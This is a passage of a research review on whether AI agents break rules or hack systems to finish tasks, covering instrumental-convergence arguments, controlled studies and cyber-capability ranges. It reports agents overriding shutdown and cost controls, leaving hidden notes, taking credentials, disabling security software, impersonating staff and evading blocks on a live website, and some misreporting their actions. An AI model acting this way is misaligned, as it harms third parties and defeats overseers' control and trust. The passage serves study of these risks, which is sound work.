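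Thorstad's most damaging objection is to the argument's reliance on counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. A defender could accept this, in which case designers have an easy way to make agents safe. Or the defender could reply that a sensible agent would see all of Dreamland as much the same, but then we can no longer infer much about what the agent will do from the number of states.

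The same method works on the credential example. Suppose an agent can either take a credential that opens three outcomes or report failure in any of ten wordings. Reporting is the better choice for ten-thirteenths of goals if each wording counts as a separate outcome, but taking the credential is again better for three-quarters of goals if all ten wordings count as one. Someone has to decide which differences matter to the agent, and that requires knowing its goal, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

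Thorstad also argues that shuffled values reveal little about an agent with values of its own. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and most shuffles of his values would favour a crime, but having more crimes available doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He expects a capable AI system to learn good values in a similar way if developers choose its training environments reasonably well. His argument depends mostly on that condition, and training that scores only finished results does not meet it.

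The philosopher Christian Tarsney replied to both critics in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and defended a limited version of the claim. He defines a position as giving an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. If a position widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, an agent with almost any goal will choose it and accept some risk to get it.

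Tarsney concedes that real choices seldom fit this pattern, since most open some possibilities and close others. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose, for example, that there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the first position, because it can avoid that outcome with certainty rather than with a probability of 5/6. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the rest prefers the second, because it has a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome rather than 1/3.

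Tarsney argues that an agent's incentive to seek power is easier to predict when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would serve almost any goal. He thinks we may learn relatively little from the argument in a world where many actors check one another. Most agents on company networks are in this second situation, where a stolen credential might give an agent control of a server but could also lead to an investigation. Thorstad's 2026 paper does not respond to Tarsney's results. On hacking, though, their positions are closer than their conclusions suggest, because Tarsney leaves open whether trained agents will have anything like random goals.

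### Habit and imitation

A trained agent might also break into a system without working out that doing so serves its goal. Training may have rewarded earlier shortcuts often enough for probing the surroundings to become a habit. This could happen in stages:

1. During training, the model attempts a large number of tasks with tools. In a few attempts it happens to look through unrelated files or test whether a restriction really holds.
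2. Some of this probing turns up a shortcut, such as an answer key or an unprotected password.
3. The scorer checks only the result, so training reinforces the probing along with the rest of the attempt.
4. The tasks differ, but probing pays off in many of them, so the model learns to probe whenever it gets stuck.
5. After release, the agent meets an obstacle, probes, finds a credential that works and uses it.

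A simplified calculation shows how fast such a habit could grow. Suppose a model probes in 2% of its attempts at difficult tasks, and that attempts with probing succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 10% of the time. If each new version of the model probes at the rate found among the previous version's successful attempts, that rate rises from 2% to 11% after one round, 42% after two and 82% after three. If the tasks are impossible without probing, the rate jumps to 100% after one round. The model doesn't have to think about why probing works at any stage. Real training changes a model in smaller steps, and a constraint that keeps it close to an earlier version would slow the process further.

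Simpler systems have carried learned tendencies into settings where those tendencies no longer made sense. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to cut down trees as fast as possible when trees were plentiful, then caused deforestation in new environments. Keys are useful for opening chests, so an observer could easily have mistaken the collecting for a plan. Thorstad doubts that language models would make such mistakes, because they can explain what is wrong with hoarding keys, as GPT-4o did when he asked. But a model can describe a mistake correctly and still make it halfway through a long task, when training has rewarded that behaviour many times. OpenAI's training records provide evidence about whether its agents learned shortcuts this way.

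Imitation is a third possible explanation, and it requires neither a plan nor a reward. Language models learn from text that includes reports of real break-ins, solutions to hacking puzzles and stories about brilliant intruders. In those texts, someone who finds a locked system usually tries to get in, and people rarely write about the times they left one alone. A model that imitates its training text may therefore start acting like a hacker when its situation resembles a hacking story. The broad training text that Thorstad counts on to teach models morality also teaches them how intruders behave. Which lesson a model applies could depend on small details, such as whether a task looks like a puzzle or an office chore.

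### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations allow for an agent that hacks when it gets stuck. They differ more clearly on what else it should do.

| | Reasoning from a goal | Learned habit | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New situations | The agent hacks when this serves its goal, even by methods that training never rewarded. | It probes in places that resemble its training tasks, sometimes to no purpose. | It hacks when the scene resembles a puzzle or a hacking story. |
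| Blocked routes | Hacking rises when the permitted route closes and falls when the risks or penalties grow. | Hacking rises most if training rewarded ways around similar blocks, and changes in risk have less effect. | Hacking rises if the block looks like a challenge to solve, so wording matters more than risk. |
| No rewarded shortcuts in training | A capable agent may still hack if its goal gives little weight to authorization. | Hacking should be rare. | Hacking can appear even before reinforcement learning. |

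An experiment that only blocks the permitted route can't separate these explanations, because hacking could increase under all of them. It helps to include tasks in which the permitted route works and the agent can also reach a credential it doesn't need. An agent that reasons only about the present task has no reason to take the credential, but one with a habit of probing may take it anyway, much as the game agent collected keys it didn't need. An agent might also take the credential as a resource for later tasks, so the experimenter would need to check whether the agent expects any.

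Researchers can also vary the incentives and the wording separately. If an agent hacks less when it learns that someone will detect the intrusion, with the rest of the task unchanged, this suggests it is weighing consequences. If it hacks less when the instructions call the task routine maintenance rather than a challenge, imitation becomes more likely. The second result is harder to interpret, because the word "challenge" may also lead an agent to think that hacking is authorized. Anthropic's models mostly treated the real companies they reached as part of an exercise, so imitation and a belief that they were authorized could both explain their behavior.

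The most direct test of the habit explanation is to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, as researchers have done with saved versions of OLMo-3, an open model. More hacking after training would fit the habit explanation but wouldn't prove it, because the training can also make a model better at planning and using tools. A stronger experiment would train two copies on the same tasks and reward only one of them for shortcuts. If both became equally skilled but only the copy rewarded for shortcuts hacked, habit would be the better explanation.

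Even then, training might have taught the rewarded copy a goal rather than a habit. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could reinforce goals that lead very capable systems to seek power. A system with such a goal would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, and the high reward this earned would strengthen the goal. It should then behave worse once it believed that training was over. A habit should change less with that belief, as long as the task stays the same.

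An agent's written reasoning can be evidence that it is following a plan, but it isn't conclusive. A model may write "I need this password to finish the task" because it has compared its options, because training rewarded attempts that contained similar sentences, or because it is imitating text in which hackers explain themselves. The reasoning is stronger evidence if changing the facts it mentions, such as whether the password is needed, also changes what the agent does.

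One break-in can also have several causes. In the calculation above, the model probed in 2% of attempts before training rewarded probing, and imitation could account for that 2%. Rewards could then make probing common, and a more capable model could learn to probe whatever is currently blocking it. Developers would need a different remedy for each cause. Better scorers would stop rewarding shortcuts, clearer instructions would make a task look less like a puzzle, and credit for honestly reporting failure would give a planning agent a reason to stop.

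## Experiments on when agents break rules to finish a task

In an early experiment in 2025, the research group Palisade had AI agents play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, on a system where the agents could also change the stored position of the pieces. Some agents stopped trying to win by playing and rewrote the position in their favour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 attempted this in 74% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 8%. Agents were especially likely to do it when they had information that normal play could not win.

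Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, accept the result for o3 but object to Palisade's definition of a hack. That definition also covered unexpected moves, on the theory that the agent might be trying to confuse its opponent, so an agent that just played badly could count as a hacker.

"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee named Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and researchers took such signs as evidence that she could build new phrases. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been giving Nim cues for the right signs.

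Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the scheming research. Many claims rest on striking anecdotes, with no count of how often the behaviour occurs. Many experiments lack a proper control condition. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers on hazardous topics and it did, which shows little except that models follow instructions. Some scenarios lead the model toward bad behaviour. A well-known study found that a model would blackmail an employee, but the researchers had closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The critics also object to words such as "pretending" where a simpler explanation would do. They accept that models might scheme, but they think the evidence so far can't settle whether they do.

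The same faults could spoil an experiment on hacking. If researchers tell an agent to succeed no matter what, and make a break-in the only way to do so, a break-in may show only that the agent follows instructions.

### Seven office tasks with a shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) avoid most of these faults in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave agents seven ordinary jobs in simulated workplaces, each with policy documents, logs and command-line tools. Every job has an official route and a shortcut. The instructions don't mention the shortcut, so the agent has to come across it while working.

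| Job | Official route | Shortcut | Is the shortcut unauthorized access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and ask for more quota | Submit it under a more powerful account that the agent has no right to use | Yes |
| Cover a shortfall in a team's cloud budget | Scale down services and ask for an extension | Move another team's credits without approval from finance | Partly, since the credits belong to someone else |
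| Get a report through an audit | Reconcile the ledger | Make a transfer involving a restricted reserve | Partly, since the reserve is off limits |
| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Pause and acknowledge the maintenance | Override the maintenance controls | No, but the agent tampers with a control |
| Save a model's training run before a cost-control shutdown | Export the work and ask for an extension | Disable the cost or shutdown controls | No, but the agent tampers with a control |
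| Finish analyses before a machine closes down | Submit through the official tool and ask for an extension | Subvert the shutdown controls | No, but the agent tampers with a control |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Use the official handover queue | Leave hidden notes for future sessions | No |

Only the job with the more powerful account clearly fits the definition of intrusion. Moving another team's credits resembles the gym case. The workplace provides the means for most of the shortcuts, so the experiment measures agents' propensity to break rules much more than their hacking skill.

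Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten models three times on each combination of seven jobs and eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program inspected the files and system settings to determine whether the agent had finished the job and whether it had taken the shortcut. The score didn't depend on what the agent wrote about its reasons.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, including two that the researchers added after reading the records. The paper gives the counts for two conditions and the differences between most of the others, and the remaining counts can be calculated from these.

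| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the rules forbid the shortcut and the official route works | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, but with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, but with critical stakes | 4 |
| Baseline, but with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| The rules allow the shortcut | 17 |
| The rules allow the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
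| The rules forbid the shortcut and the official route is blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. The overall figure of 5.1% combines runs with and without a blocked route, and it includes 18 cases in which the rules allowed the shortcut. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs (2.0%).

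The classic argument predicts an increase of this kind. But in 173 of the 210 blocked runs, the agents did not take the shortcut. In one version of the budget job, the official measures left a team 500 credits short. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, took the credits from another team and wrote that finance could reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

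Higher stakes made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence against the argument because the official route was open in those conditions. Whenever it was open, agents finished the job 98.9% of the time, so they had little reason to break a rule, however important the job was. A better test would raise the stakes and block the route together, but none of the eight conditions does this. The monitoring result is also hard to interpret, because the baseline had only four cases and monitoring could hardly have reduced that number much.

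The cases were also concentrated in a few models and jobs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, together accounting for 66.3% of all cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, and none of the other six models exceeded 6.5%. The gap between the Gemini models and the rest was 14.8 percentage points. The researchers estimated its uncertainty by resampling jobs and models, which gave a 95% interval of 3.4 to 28.4 points. They warn against drawing conclusions about whole families of models.

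Three jobs (the budget shortfall, the software rollout and the analyses on a closing machine) produced 73 of the 86 cases. The other four jobs, including the one with the more powerful account, produced 13 cases in 960 runs. The study therefore provides good evidence that agents sometimes cross a written limit, but little evidence about unauthorized access in the strict sense.

A separate review of the 86 cases looked at what the agents did before taking the shortcut, and confirmed 83 as shortcuts toward the job. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the relevant rule. Most cases therefore probably weren't due to simple ignorance, though opening a document doesn't prove that the agent understood it or gave it any weight. In some runs, the agent's final report also misdescribed what it had done. AI models carried out most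 of the review, and nobody has checked their classifications against human judgment. In two of the three rejected cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed the rules, and the scoring program appears to have misread a harmless command.

### What a useless shortcut shows about motive

To control for motive, one condition includes a shortcut that the rules allow but that doesn't help finish the job. Agents took the useful shortcut in 17 runs and the useless one in a single run, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. If they took shortcuts out of a habit of trying every tool, or in imitation of hacking stories, the two rates should be about the same. Usefulness therefore seems to affect the choice, as expected if agents take the shortcut as a means to finish the job.

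The comparison has a weakness, because the rules allow the shortcut in both conditions. An agent that uses a permitted tool only when it helps hasn't shown any willingness to break a rule. A more informative experiment would block the official route, forbid the shortcut, and then compare a useful shortcut with a useless one. The difference could also come from a learned habit, if training had taught agents to try only tools that look relevant to the problem. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues write that their results don't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, and a test of it would need agents with many different final goals.

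They also ran a small follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three jobs that had produced the most cases. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. They then tested three changes separately: a general reminder to report obstacles, a clear statement of the rule for that job, and an official way to record that the job was blocked. Each change reduced the number of shortcuts to 4 in 18 runs.

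The official way to record a blocked job works like the higher reward for honest failure in the worked example, because the scoring program counted such a report as finishing the job. Fourteen of the 18 runs ended with such a report. But the simple reminder reduced shortcuts by the same amount without offering any credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in 7 of 9 runs without the reminder and in none with it, while Gemini 3 Flash went only from 6 to 4. At least for the Pro model, the earlier shortcuts don't seem to come from a strong preference for finishing no matter what.

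This study answers the objections in *Lessons from a Chimp* better than the others discussed here. It measures how often the behaviour occurs, changes one condition at a time, and uses a baseline that doesn't push the agent toward the shortcut. Reviewers found clear remarks by the agent that it might be in a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, and in ten of those the agent didn't take the shortcut. An agent could still suspect a test without mentioning it.

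### Whether reinforcement learning makes it worse

If rule-breaking is a learned habit, it should become more common during reinforcement learning. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, using OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released versions saved at many points in training. The developers trained the model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

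Alparslan and colleagues gave the same 76 written scenarios to 16 saved model versions. The scenarios cover six kinds of behaviour, including hacking computer systems, evading shutdown and deception. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as instrumental behaviour.

| Version of the model | Share of answers showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
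| After training on pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, final version | 11.8% |

The final version showed the behaviour less than half as often as the version trained only on example answers. Between those two versions, the behaviour disappeared in 13 scenarios and appeared in 3 others. The paper's abstract and body give different p-values for the drop, but all are below 0.05. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested only two versions of it.

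Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise during RLVR followed by a decline. The evidence is better for the decline than for the rise. Most of the increase happened before RLVR began, and from step 50 to step 175 the rate stayed between 34% and 41%, close to where it started. The peak at step 200 is a single measurement with a 95% interval from 34% to 58%. The two AI judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also disagreed most at that step, giving the same verdict on 55% of answers, compared with 88% for the final version.

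The results count against the simple claim that any reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek power or break rules. They are much weaker evidence about agents that hack, because the model had no tools and only had to write what it would do. Its training rewarded correct answers to problems that, as Alparslan and colleagues point out, offer little direct reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone. If agents learn to hack because training rewarded shortcuts, a model that never had the chance to earn reward that way shouldn't have learned to look for them. The paper also doesn't break the results down by kind of behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the answers about hacking followed the same trend as the rest.

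Its scenarios are also open to the criticism about leading prompts. In one, the model is organizing a climate conference that skeptics may disrupt. The instructions ask for its planned actions, including steps "that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that suggests something covert is partly answering the question. Alparslan and colleagues tested whether harmful wording could explain the fall, and it didn't seem to. Since every version faced the same scenarios, comparing versions is more reliable than relying on any single percentage. However, the researchers cut every answer off after 1,024 tokens (word pieces), which could distort the comparison. If later versions used more of those tokens for reasoning, they may have reached a plan less often.

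### Weighing a goal against a harm

The worked example assumed that an agent weighs what it gains by finishing a task against a penalty for breaking a rule. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested whether a real model behaves this way. They tested only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is older than any model in *Instrumental Choices*. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, in which the model must either do the harm or lose the goal.

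They first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and used the answers to place all the goals on one scale and all the harms on another. They then gave it each conflict as a choice between two labelled answers and measured how strongly it leaned toward the harmful one. A simple formula accounts for much of the result:

Lean toward harm = *a* + *b* × (importance of the goal) − *c* × (severity of the harm)

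Here *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. The formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts not used in the fitting, while importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. In this model, a harm's severity is a finite penalty that an important enough goal can outweigh, as in the worked example.

The model also acted on its choices. Jaipersaud and Creager placed one of the two answers in the record as if the model had given it, then asked the model to act by calling a tool. After the harmful answer, it took the harmful action about 98% of the time. After the refusal, it did so about 3% of the time. This gives another formula:

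P(harmful action) ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × P(harmful choice)

A model with a 50% chance of choosing harm would therefore act harmfully about 51% of the time. The formula applies only when the model states a choice and then immediately acts on it.

How often the model chose harm depended heavily on how the researchers asked for a decision. They wrote 94 of the conflicts as short fictional scenarios and kept the facts the same while changing the form of the answer. When the model had to pick a label, its probability of choosing harm was 37.5%. It chose the harmful action in 47.8% of answers when it described its next step in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to call a tool. A model's answer to a question may therefore be a poor guide to what it does with tools, which is another reason to be cautious about GPT-4o's reassuring reply to Thorstad.

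In the last set of tests, the model worked as an agent in a simulated mailbox. It took the harmful action in 45.3% of runs when its instructions stated that this was the only way to save its goal. The rate fell to 25.4% when it had to work that out from messages already open, and to 2.8% when it also had to find the messages.

The 2.8% could easily pass for good behaviour. Jaipersaud and Creager separate it into two parts:

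P(harmful action) = P(agent resolves the conflict) × P(harmful action, given that it resolves the conflict)

In the hardest mailbox test, the agent neither did the harm nor refused in 84% of runs. In the other 16%, it chose harm about one time in six. A more capable agent would probably reach the decision far more often, and how often it then chose harm would depend on its values, which this test barely measured. This problem affects Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' results less, because their agents nearly always finished the job when the official route was open.

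Jaipersaud and Creager provide counts and controlled comparisons, but their conflicts are deliberately artificial because each one removes every harmless way to keep the goal. An AI judge classified the mailbox runs and agreed with a human check in 25 of 30 cases. The percentages describe one model in a forced dilemma, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm at work.

### Tests in which the shortcut was an intrusion

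The agents in Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* broke into systems, though none of their initial instructions mentioned hacking. Irregular built a working network for a fictional company and gave agents three routine jobs: looking up documents, storing backup files and drafting social media posts.

In the document job, a user asked when the chief executive would step down. Only a restricted report contained the answer. A lead agent passed the request to an analyst agent, which ran into an access restriction and apologized. The lead agent had been told not to accept refusals and to have its analysts work around obstacles creatively. It demanded further attempts in increasingly frantic terms, and in some runs it told the analyst to exploit vulnerabilities. The analyst found a flaw in the document system, gave itself administrator access and retrieved the report.

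In the backup job, security software stopped an agent from downloading a malicious file. The agent found an administrator's password, used it to turn off the security software, and finished the download. In the third job, an agent persuaded a second agent to drop its objection to publishing a password, and together they got the password past a filter meant to prevent leaks.

These results show that agents can hack without being asked to, but they give little idea of how often this happens. Irregular's summary reports the behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs" without giving a figure, and describes the underlying models only as standard leading ones. The full report adds that the backup agent was very likely to stop when the security software blocked the file, so the case it describes in detail was an exception.

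The instructions were also leading. The backup agent had orders not to "accept errors for any reason", and the page that denied the analyst access mentioned reporting security vulnerabilities. Irregular replies that developers commonly use motivational instructions because they improve performance. If so, the experiment may be realistic, but without matching runs under calmer instructions, it can't show whether the agents would have hacked without the pressure.

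In two of the jobs, the user was malicious. The user in the backup job was an attacker who wanted malware on the server, and the one in the social media job asked for a post containing the password. The document job is a better example of an agent choosing intrusion for itself, though two agents shared the choice. The lead agent turned a request for information into an order to attack, and the analyst carried it out. Irregular has a commercial interest in these findings. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* describes it as a company that conducts cybersecurity evaluations, and in its report Irregular urges businesses to treat their own agents as a possible threat.

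In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported how often agents completed a supply-chain attack in a simulation. Such an attack reaches a target through software or a supplier that the target relies on. The targets were out of scope, and nobody had asked for the attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber activity switched off. The simulation put no real organization at risk, unlike the Institute's July 2026 incident on the live internet.

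Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's, but the rate depends on both propensity and capability, so Astra may not have been four times as willing to attack. To use invented figures, if both models had tried in 40% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, the results would have been almost exactly those the Institute reported, with no difference in propensity. Separate counts of attempts and successes would show how much of the gap came from propensity and how much from capability.

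### An impossible task and a live website

In October 2026, an experiment on impossible tasks reached a real organization. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, was testing whether agents would use unauthorized methods when a task had no solution. It told them to obtain the official answers to ten problems from FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test run by the research organization Epoch AI. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, the problems did not exist. In its instructions, the company repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up.

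On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and private test records. The Russian-language site AndreyEx gives the fullest account, relaying a BleepingComputer report on the two organizations' posts. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy entry point and a "hotline" for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours it had received 36,411 requests at the decoy and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. It also recorded an attempted attack on a database and more than 200 attempts to reach FrontierMath's evaluation logs.

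Trajectory Labs discovered this when it read the agents' transcripts, and it told Epoch the next morning. They agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents recognized the copy and got back to the real site. Trajectory Labs blocked their route, and an agent found another. After direct connections were also blocked, an agent obtained the site's public pages through an outside service. Agents also set up an improvised message board to share methods. One of them used a method from the board to get credentials, but this was on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site.

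From 26 October, Epoch agreed to more tests with internet access, and the agents sent over 65,000 further requests to the decoy. Trajectory Labs then moved the agents to an environment without internet access. In all three completed runs there, the agents disabled a mock control that appeared to block their network access.

The request totals don't show how many agents kept to permitted methods or how many separate decisions the agents made. They come to roughly 900 requests per agent on the first day, and an agent can send that many by running a short program. The accounts describe attempts to get private data from Epoch's live site but no successful theft.

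The agents' repeated attempts to get around each new block are more telling. Some had recognized that they were using a copy of the site by the time they looked for a way back to the live one. They might not have known why Trajectory Labs had made the copy, and none of the accounts mentions an instruction to stay away from the live site. But posing as an employee to get private records is hard to mistake for a permitted way of looking something up.

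The order never to give up makes the cause uncertain, because it may have led the agents to keep going when they would otherwise have reported that the problems didn't exist. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs never asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, so the agents chose those methods themselves, even if the order made them persist. Researchers would need to repeat the impossible task without the order, and run a solvable task with it, to separate the effects of the two. OpenAI has made a related comparison by testing how its production instructions change its models' behaviour. The press accounts of the Trajectory Labs experiment describe no control group, so it remains a detailed case study of the kind that Summerfield and colleagues consider too weak to support a general claim.

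Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, running with its built-in safeguards on. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* notes that Epoch could not confirm this independently. The case is hard to connect with the high rates for two older Gemini models in *Instrumental Choices*, because those models faced milder instructions and different tasks, and Trajectory Labs' experiment offers no comparison with other developers' models.

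Trajectory Labs admitted that it had started the experiments without Epoch's permission or enough protections of its own. It suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, and now recommends that researchers run such experiments only in fully isolated environments, even when the task has nothing to do with security.

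## Tests of whether models have the skill to break into systems

Whether an attempt like the one on Epoch's website succeeds depends partly on the agent's skill. Testers measure this skill by telling an agent to attack a system and recording how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It started by questioning chatbots, then used hacking puzzles, and later built simulated company networks as models mastered the easier tests.

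### Puzzles and known flaws

The simplest of these tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest usually require more than ten years in the field. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

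A puzzle tests one skill at a time and is designed to have a solution. On a real network, an agent may spend hours on a machine with no usable flaw, and when it does find a flaw, it may only reach another machine that it also has to break into.

Other tests use flaws in real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the agent 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. The agent has to turn each one into a working exploit and earns credit for each stage it reaches, the last of which is running code of the attacker's choosing on the target. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran the test with AISI and found that the most capable models reached this last stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. These are hard problems in widely used software, but the agent doesn't have to discover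 the flaws or use the access it gains.

### A time horizon for hacking

AISI also converts scores on its short tasks into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Length here means the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. AISI assigns a human time to each task, runs the model on all of them, and estimates how long a task can be before the model's success rate drops below 80%. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes, so it should succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

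To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the strongest models at each date:

Horizon after *t* months = starting horizon × 2^(*t*/*d*)

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a November 2025 estimate of 8 months for the doubling time of horizons, and a revised estimate of 4.7 months from February 2026. The first implies that horizons grow about 2.8-fold in a year, and the second about 5.9-fold.

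Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A horizon of 16 minutes that doubles every 4.7 months takes about 23 months to reach eight hours. Mythos Preview arrived just over six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out. AISI doesn't know whether the two models mark the start of a faster trend or a single leap.

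The estimates have wide margins of error. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the tests can't show where the newest models begin to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because without the limit the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models look weaker than they are but keeps comparisons consistent.

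AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The trend also appears outside AISI's tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The Lyptus study used a 50% success rate, which gives longer time horizons than a higher rate would. At that success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about three hours.

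### The Last Ones

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists seven stages of an attack on an organization: scouting the target, getting in, securing a foothold, collecting credentials, gaining more powerful access, moving to other machines, and reaching the objective. An agent can be good at each stage and still fail to combine them into a complete attack.

AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to test whether models can carry out an attack on a company network. It simulates a network with about 20 machines in four sections, and a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The agent begins with access to the network, so the range mostly leaves out the work of getting in.

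| Model | Date of results | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

By July, CAISI had reported that four publicly released models whose developers keep the weights private had completed the attack. The best two succeeded in 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 attempts.

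Small improvements in reliability can have a large effect on a task this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the agent had one try at each, a success rate of 96.3% per step would give it about a 30% chance of finishing. Raising that rate to 98.4% would double the chance to about 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can often try again, but the calculation helps explain how models went from never finishing to finishing regularly within a few months.

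Ten attempts are too few to measure the rate precisely. A model that completes the range 45% of the time would complete it in three or fewer of ten attempts in about 27% of tests, and in six or more in about 26%. So the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to luck. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first version never did.

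The Last Ones had no active defenders and lacked common defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers had also built in a route to the end. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### A better-protected network

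*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports AISI's next major result, from a range with stronger protection and no planted route. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

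The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that watches each machine for signs of attack. The agents had no login credentials, and their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research section.

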